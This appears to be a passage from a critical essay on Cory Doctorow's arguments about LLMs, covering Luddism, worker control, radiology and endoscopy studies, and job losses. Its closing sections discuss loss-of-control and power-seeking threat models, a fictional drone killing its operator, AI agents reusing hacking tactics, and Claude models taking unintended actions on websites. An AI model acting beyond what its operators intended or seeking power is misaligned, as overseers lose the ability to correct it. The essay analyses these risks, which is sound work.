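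Doctorow expected complaints and answered them in advance. He wrote that people who refuse LLMs because of their origins have fallen into "purity culture", which reduces politics to careful shopping. Anyone who refused every technology with a bad history could not use a computer. William Shockley, who shared the Nobel Prize for the transistor, was a racist, and RAND, which did work for the American military, helped develop the kind of network the internet runs on. Doctorow thinks it is better to seize a technology from its makers and release free versions of it.

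The German technology critic tante replied within two days with an essay, *Acting ethically in an imperfect world*. Hähnel (2026) quotes his main complaint, that Doctorow had invented an absurd opponent, in *A Critique Of A Critique (Of LLMs And Technology Critique In General)*. According to tante, most critics of LLMs object to how companies produce and use them, and few care whether the makers are pure. Hong Minhee's *Acting materialistically in an imperfect world* lists the objections: the electricity and water that LLMs consume, training data collected without consent, the bad treatment of workers in poorer countries who label that data, and damage to shared resources such as open-source software.

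On this point tante is right. Doctorow's examples are about bad people who made useful things, while the objections are about harm done to other people in making the technology. In a July post, *Discernment*, he answered several complaints in detail. He says his spellchecker uses no more energy than blurring a picture and sends no data to anyone. He adds that a ban on copying texts to analyse them would also rule out the *Oxford English Dictionary*. But his energy figure covers only running the model, and neither post discusses the energy used to train it or the people who labelled the data.

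Pennisi makes the same complaint about the 2026 book, writing that it mentions the hidden human labour behind AI only to show that the systems are less capable than they seem, and the environmental harm of training only in passing. The criticism is fair by Doctorow's own standard, because data labellers are among the people a technology "does it to". In the 2022 column he counted such people, blaming textile machines for the growth of slavery in the cotton fields and the eviction of tenant farmers to make room for sheep. With LLMs he mostly considers the people affected once the product is in use.

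The charge of hypocrisy is weaker. Hong agrees with tante that Doctorow has a double standard, because Doctorow refuses on principle to open an account on the social network Bluesky. But Doctorow says signing up would bind him permanently to terms he considers dangerous, and he plans to run his own Bluesky server instead. He rejects an owner's terms but keeps the technology, which is also how he justifies the model on his laptop.

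Replying to tante, Hong mainly argues that tante and Doctorow both judge LLMs morally, when they should ask who owns the systems, whose labour maintains them, where the surplus goes and whether any of this can change. Hong says tante considers only one way to reclaim LLMs, building a rival to the largest models from scratch, which would cost billions of dollars and do the same environmental damage. Other ways include licences, laws that force companies to release their models, and publicly built models. flyingpenguin's *AI Is Not a Fascist Artifact*, another reply to tante, suggests public computing power and worker control over how AI is deployed.

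These proposals address complaints about ownership better than complaints about production. A public laboratory could pay its labellers properly and ask writers for permission, but it would still need a great deal of electricity. The harm done in training an existing model has already happened, and a writer who deletes the model from a laptop does not undo it. But developers keep training new models, and widespread use gives them a reason to continue. One free download probably adds very little to that incentive, though it is hard to say how much.

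Refusing to use LLMs can also put people at a disadvantage. Hong's first language is Korean, and ordinary machine translation could not convey the reasoning in tante's English essay. The site appeared to feed garbage to programs that collect text for LLMs, so Hong copied the essay by hand and gave it to an LLM. Someone already fluent in English might never notice what a reader like Hong would lose by refusing. Hähnel adds that many people cannot afford to refuse, since a working programmer with a family and a house has less freedom to refuse than a retired one.

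Doctorow is also wrong to treat refusal as an individual consumer choice, because people can refuse together, as the croppers did. A writer who privately avoids chatbots has little effect on the industry, but a union that keeps them out of a workplace has used the kind of collective power he recommends.

### How much the question owes to the Luddites

Hong supports the distinction between a machine and its owners with a passage from *Capital*, in which Marx says that workers needed time and experience to learn to make it. In Marx's view, the Luddites had not yet understood what Doctorow praises them for understanding. Hong can still ask almost the same question as Doctorow, so the question does not depend on Doctorow's version of history.

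Other writers doubt that the Luddites are a good model for the present. Schneider's *What comes after Luddism?* introduces an essay on the limits of using Luddite lore as the basis for resistance to big technology companies. A February 2025 Discourse Magazine newsletter accepts that the Luddites can inspire new thinking, but warns that a single story of resistance running from their time to ours "can blind us to a much more complicated present".

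One complication is that the people a technology affects may live far apart. The knitters of Arnold could walk to the workshops making cut-ups, and they knew which hosiers to blame. An LLM may affect a data labeller in one country, an illustrator in another and the residents of a town beside a data centre in a third. They have no employer in common, and a contract for one trade in one country would leave most of them out.

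## Asking the question of AI

Doctorow mostly applies his question to AI within individual workplaces, where it is easier to see whom a machine serves. In his September 2025 post on reverse centaurs, he tries to explain why some people describe AI tools as an ordeal while others are delighted with them. He borrows two terms from automation theory. A centaur is a person who, like a cyclist, directs the machine that helps them, while a reverse centaur is a person who has to serve the machine.

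In his December 2025 lecture, Doctorow gives the example of an Amazon delivery driver. Cameras in the van track where the driver looks, check for singing and report missed quotas to the boss. The van can't drive itself or carry a parcel to the porch, so Amazon needs a driver to do both, and it sets a pace that wears the driver out.

### Two freelancers

Early in the summer of 2025, a Hearst newspaper supplement recommended books that a chatbot had made up. The freelancer credited with the list was embarrassed and apologised. Jason Koebler, a journalist at 404 Media, then noticed that the same man had written almost the whole 64-page supplement. As an intern, Koebler had compiled similar lists in a team of three, with an experienced journalist in charge, supported by a fact-checking department.

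Doctorow concludes that the freelancer's real job was to be an "accountability sink", Dan Davies's term for an arrangement that diverts blame from the people who make the decisions. The publisher saved what it would have paid dozens of people, and the freelancer took the blame for the result.

Doctorow is a freelance writer too. He once wanted to quote a podcast but couldn't remember which one, so he downloaded Whisper, a free transcription model from OpenAI, and ran it on the last thirty hours of audio he had listened to. An hour or two later he searched the transcripts, found the quote and checked it against the recording. He calls himself a centaur in this case because he decided how to use the AI.

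Both men used software that makes mistakes, but only Doctorow had time to check its output. He concedes that nobody knows whether the publisher told the other freelancer to use AI. If the freelancer chose the tool himself, he was, on a strict reading of the definition, a centaur who did a sloppy job. Doctorow answers that the freelancer had to use AI because no one could have filled the supplement alone without it.

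That is persuasive, but it means that what matters is who sets the workload and the pay, not who picks the tool. Many people also fall somewhere between the two labels. A translator who takes up AI because rivals have used it to halve their prices has no boss requiring it, but still has little choice.

Doctorow's 2026 book turns the contrast into a general rule. In a passage that Solove quotes, Doctorow writes that when some people swear a tool is useless and others swear by it, "you can bet" that the first group had AI imposed on them and the second chose it. This is a reasonable guess, but people also choose tools that disappoint them and come to like tools their employers chose. A survey could test the rule fairly cheaply by asking workers whether they or their employers chose their AI tools, and how much they like them.

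### What employers are buying

The book explains why Doctorow expects employers to impose AI so often. A technology company that dominates its market has little room to grow, yet its share price depends on growth. In the lecture, Doctorow says investors pay $36 for each dollar Amazon earns and only $10 for each dollar earned by Target, a mature retailer. Executives therefore need a new growth story whenever the old one runs out. The story for AI is that employers will replace workers, keep half of the saved wages and pay the other half to the AI company.

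Doctorow thinks that AI can't do most people's jobs, but that a salesman can convince their bosses it can. He expects the investment bubble to burst and wants to speed that up, because companies are firing experienced people they may never be able to rehire.

Doctorow uses programmers as one example. He says those who love AI are nearly all senior and decide for themselves when to use it, often for chores that are fiddly to write but easy to check. Employers would rather have AI write most of the code and people review it. He considers reviewing the dullest part of the job and the hardest to do well, because the AI's mistakes look so much like working code.

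Doctorow makes the same point about automation generally in *Cory Doctorow* (McGuirk, 2026), an interview in the left-wing British magazine *Red Pepper*. He says that when workers lead automation, they tend to use the time it saves to do better work, while bosses use it to get more output for less money.

### The radiology example

Doctorow told his lecture audience that he had a very treatable cancer, so he had a personal interest in his main example. He imagines a hospital where each radiologist reads about 100 X-rays a day. The hospital buys an AI system that instantly checks their readings. When it flags a tumour they may have missed, they look again, which cuts each radiologist's daily total to 98. Radiology becomes slightly more expensive and, he hopes, more accurate.

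Doctorow would be delighted with this, but he doesn't believe anyone is investing hundreds of billions of dollars to make radiology more expensive. He expects the salesman to suggest firing nine in ten radiologists instead. The hospital would save $20 million a year, pay the AI company $10 million and keep the rest. The remaining radiologists would check and sign the AI's diagnoses, and they would be held responsible if it missed a tumour.

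He doesn't say how fast they would have to work, but his numbers are enough to calculate it. If the hospital takes as many X-rays as before, each remaining radiologist has to sign off 1,000 a day. In an eight-hour day, that cuts the time for each X-ray from almost five minutes to less than thirty seconds, though both hospitals could be using the same software.

Besides speed, Doctorow blames "automation blindness", the difficulty of staying alert for something that rarely happens. Airport screeners are very good at spotting water bottles, which they see all day, but miss guns and bombs that government testers smuggle past them.

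He also considers a patient who is sorry for America's 32,000 radiologists but would accept the loss of their jobs in return for scans that everyone can afford. Doctorow replies that the scans will be worse, so patients and radiologists are on the same side. He doesn't argue that the radiologists deserve their jobs, and the alliance he describes depends on the AI doing the job badly.

### Whether AI can do the job

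The best evidence on this comes from breast screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the full results of a randomised trial in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. Researchers assigned 105,915 women either to this double reading or to screening with AI, according to the ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. The AI sorted the scans into those that needed one radiologist and those that needed two, and helped the radiologists find suspicious areas.

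Mammography screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. Specificity, the share of healthy women correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups (Diagnostic Imaging, 2026). Fewer women in the AI group developed a cancer between screenings, though that difference could be chance. Interim results had already shown 44% less reading work for radiologists, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*.

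In Sweden, AI improved accuracy and saved labour, whereas in Doctorow's example one hospital uses it to get better accuracy with more labour and the other to save labour with less accuracy. Automation blindness didn't cancel out the benefit in Sweden, even though well under one mammogram in a hundred shows a cancer.

The trial still doesn't support dismissing nine in ten radiologists, because at least one radiologist read every scan. Much of the saving also came from dropping the second reader. American hospitals mostly use one reader per mammogram, so they have less to save.

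Doctorow's question of whom technology serves applies to the 44% saving. AJMC, a journal of managed care, quotes Jessie Gommers as saying that radiologists could spend the time on other clinical tasks, which might shorten waiting times. A hospital could also use the saving to employ fewer radiologists. The trial measured how well the AI worked, but the hospital's managers will decide who benefits.

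Doctorow has better evidence for a slower harm. In the *Red Pepper* interview he says that people who only oversee an AI gradually lose the ability to catch its errors, and his book cites a study of endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera. The study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), followed nineteen experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to mark possible growths on the video during an examination.

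The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before it arrived and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients before AI arrived and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards.

Lost skill is a plausible explanation, but the study was observational and the centres had also become busier. They did 1,382 examinations in the second period, including those with AI, so tired doctors might account for some of the drop. The rate with AI was 25.3%, still lower than before. That could mean the AI only partly made up for lost skill, or that the patients or working conditions had changed.

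If the doctors did lose skill, the finding complicates Doctorow's argument as well as supporting it. They did the examinations themselves while the AI pointed things out, rather than signing off a machine's diagnoses at impossible speed. That is very close to the second opinion he would welcome at his own hospital. So centaurs may lose skill too, and if they do, workers would need regular practice without the tool, as well as control over it, to keep their skills.

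Call centres are a harder case for Doctorow because employers there may already need fewer people. Revelio Labs (2026), a workforce data firm, reports in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* that call centre employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The fall began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. In the middle-income countries Revelio studied, half of the workers who move on find other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay.

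These figures don't show whether the chatbots answer customers well or whether salesmen have merely convinced the bosses that they do. Other causes may have contributed. But a worker who moves to a lower-paid job loses the same pay whatever the reason.

### If AI can do it after all

Doctorow's claim that "AI can't do your job" was already too sweeping in December 2025, and it is much less plausible a year later. AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In September 2026, according to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"*, about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. This doesn't mean AI can do every job, but Doctorow can no longer safely assume that it is generally incompetent.

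Doctorow's question about who AI serves would still matter if AI could do people's jobs. He concedes in the lecture that "this would still be a problem", because society would have to decide what to do with everyone AI put out of work. The shearing frame did the croppers' work well enough for the mill owners to buy it, and it was still worth asking who would gain from it.

His strategy depends much more on the assumption. If AI reads scans better than people do, patients have a reason to side with the hospital, and radiologists can no longer count on them as allies. Workers also have less bargaining power when an employer can manage without them, whether they strike at one company or use the sectoral bargaining he recommends. In the lecture he mentions mass unemployment only briefly. Someone who expects AI to become good at most work would need to hear much more about how people without bargaining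 power would get a share of what it produces.

### Doctorow in the autumn of 2026

Doctorow's position on the main point changed little in his posts and public appearances in the second half of 2026. In *Why businesses lie about AI* (Doctorow, 2026), a post of 1 August, he says there is little evidence that AI is "changing everything". He argues that if Donald Trump ordered American companies to switch off another country's chatbots, its ministries and businesses would carry on as before. But this is a claim about how much people depend on chatbots, and a country can manage without even a very capable machine.

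*Digital life doesn't have to be this way* (Larkin, 2026) reports that Doctorow, speaking at Harvard on 30 September, described some of what AI can do as "super-cool" but doubted that it would ever justify its costs. He also called his book the greatest literary blunder of his life, because he had hoped to dismiss the panic about AI and people now wanted to talk to him about it even more.

*Separable* (Doctorow, 2026), a post of 3 November, mentions the mathematical results. Doctorow calls the AI companies' recent feats "extremely flash demos" meant to keep investors' money coming, and says most people aren't qualified to judge the mathematics. He compares AI to Edison's phonograph, which audiences at first couldn't tell from a live performer. They soon learned to hear the difference, and he thinks many people have likewise learned to recognise a chatbot's writing.

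This comparison works better for prose than for proofs. A reader may care whether anyone meant the words of a poem, but a computer-checked proof or a correct diagnosis is valid no matter who or what produced it.

Doctorow's view of AI has changed most on software. His post of 30 November includes the line "Vibe coding fixes all the things", about getting AI to write programs from plain descriptions. Even allowing for the jokey phrasing, he credits AI with more than he did a year earlier, when he mostly praised it for doing programmers' chores.

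### When nobody directs the machine

Doctorow dismisses fears of loss of control, the risk that an AI system pursues ends that no person chose and that people cannot stop it. He thinks such stories are untrue and good for business. In *Ayyyyyy Eyeeeee* (Doctorow, 2023), he discusses a US Air Force colonel's account of a simulation in which an AI drone killed its operator for getting in the way. The colonel later admitted that it was only a thought experiment, but the story had already spread widely, which Doctorow explains by saying that "it's got a business-model".

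In the lecture, Doctorow calls the idea that AI will become sentient and turn everyone into paperclips "facially absurd". He says that feeding more words and computing power to a word-guessing program won't give it a mind, just as breeding faster horses won't produce a locomotive. AI bosses love people who worry about this, he argues, because the worry makes their products seem powerful, which attracts investors. A ban on ending the world would also cost their companies nothing, since none of them expects to earn money from doing it.

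By September 2026 he had qualified his claim about motives. In *On the sincerity of AI bosses* (Doctorow, 2026), he accepts that some executives are truly afraid of what they are building, but thinks they sit in the same boardrooms as cynics who find the fear useful. He also notes that people inside the industry were calling for a moratorium on AI development. Those calls undercut his claim that the worriers' demands would cost AI companies nothing, since a moratorium would be very expensive for them.

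The interests of those who control AI today are weak evidence of what later systems will be able to do. Companies that sell flood insurance profit from the fear of floods, but that doesn't mean rivers won't flood.

The worry also doesn't depend on sentience. Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) breaks it into steps that a critic can dispute one at a time. The first steps are that it will become possible to build systems that make plans and understand the world well enough to carry them out, and that companies will have strong reasons to use them. The next is that making such systems reliably do what people want will be much harder than making ones that only seem to. The last is that some of them will gain power in ways nobody intended, until people can no longer correct them. None of these steps requires the system to be conscious. Doctorow could reject the conclusion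 by showing which step fails, but the locomotive joke doesn't do that.

He comes closer when he argues that AI has no intentions. *The Claude Delusion* (Doctorow, 2026) compares a chatbot's words to a sunset, which may be beautiful even though nobody chose the colours. He may well be right about what happens inside the machine. But a chess program will take an opponent's queen whether or not it wants to win, so it makes sense to play against it as though it does.

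The same difficulty affects his account of a security incident involving AI agents. In *LLMs are real, AI is fake* (Doctorow, 2026), he says the agents weren't "setting their own goals" but repeating tactics from records of human hacking contests in their training data. This could explain where the behaviour came from, but it doesn't mean the operators chose it.

When Doctorow asks who a technology does something for, he assumes that someone directs it. In every case he discusses, someone does, such as a hosier, a hospital or a publisher. If people lose control of an AI system, no one directs it. A union contract can change what an employer does with a machine, but it can't restrain a machine that the employer doesn't control. In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken actions on real websites that nobody had intended. This was very far from a catastrophe,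 but it shows that Doctorow's assumption can fail on a small scale.

Part of the question still applies to AI, since the people who decided to build the system and switch it on probably expected to benefit. Solove warns that describing AI as an uncontrollable monster hides the people responsible for its harms. This is a reasonable concern, because those people could avoid accountability by blaming the AI, but knowing who is responsible doesn't stop the system.

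The two sets of worries also overlap in the workplace. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose their influence without any machine rebelling. Economies and governments have served people partly because they needed people's work and cooperation, and each person replaced by AI reduces that need a little. A radiologist who signs 1,000 scans a day still has the authority to overrule the AI, but hardly any time to do so, and perhaps less skill each year. If many institutions work like this, people may keep the right to decide long after they have lost the ability. On this view, someone who fears loss of control has a good reason to join Doctorow's fight over reverse centaurs early, while employers still need the workers they are bargaining with.
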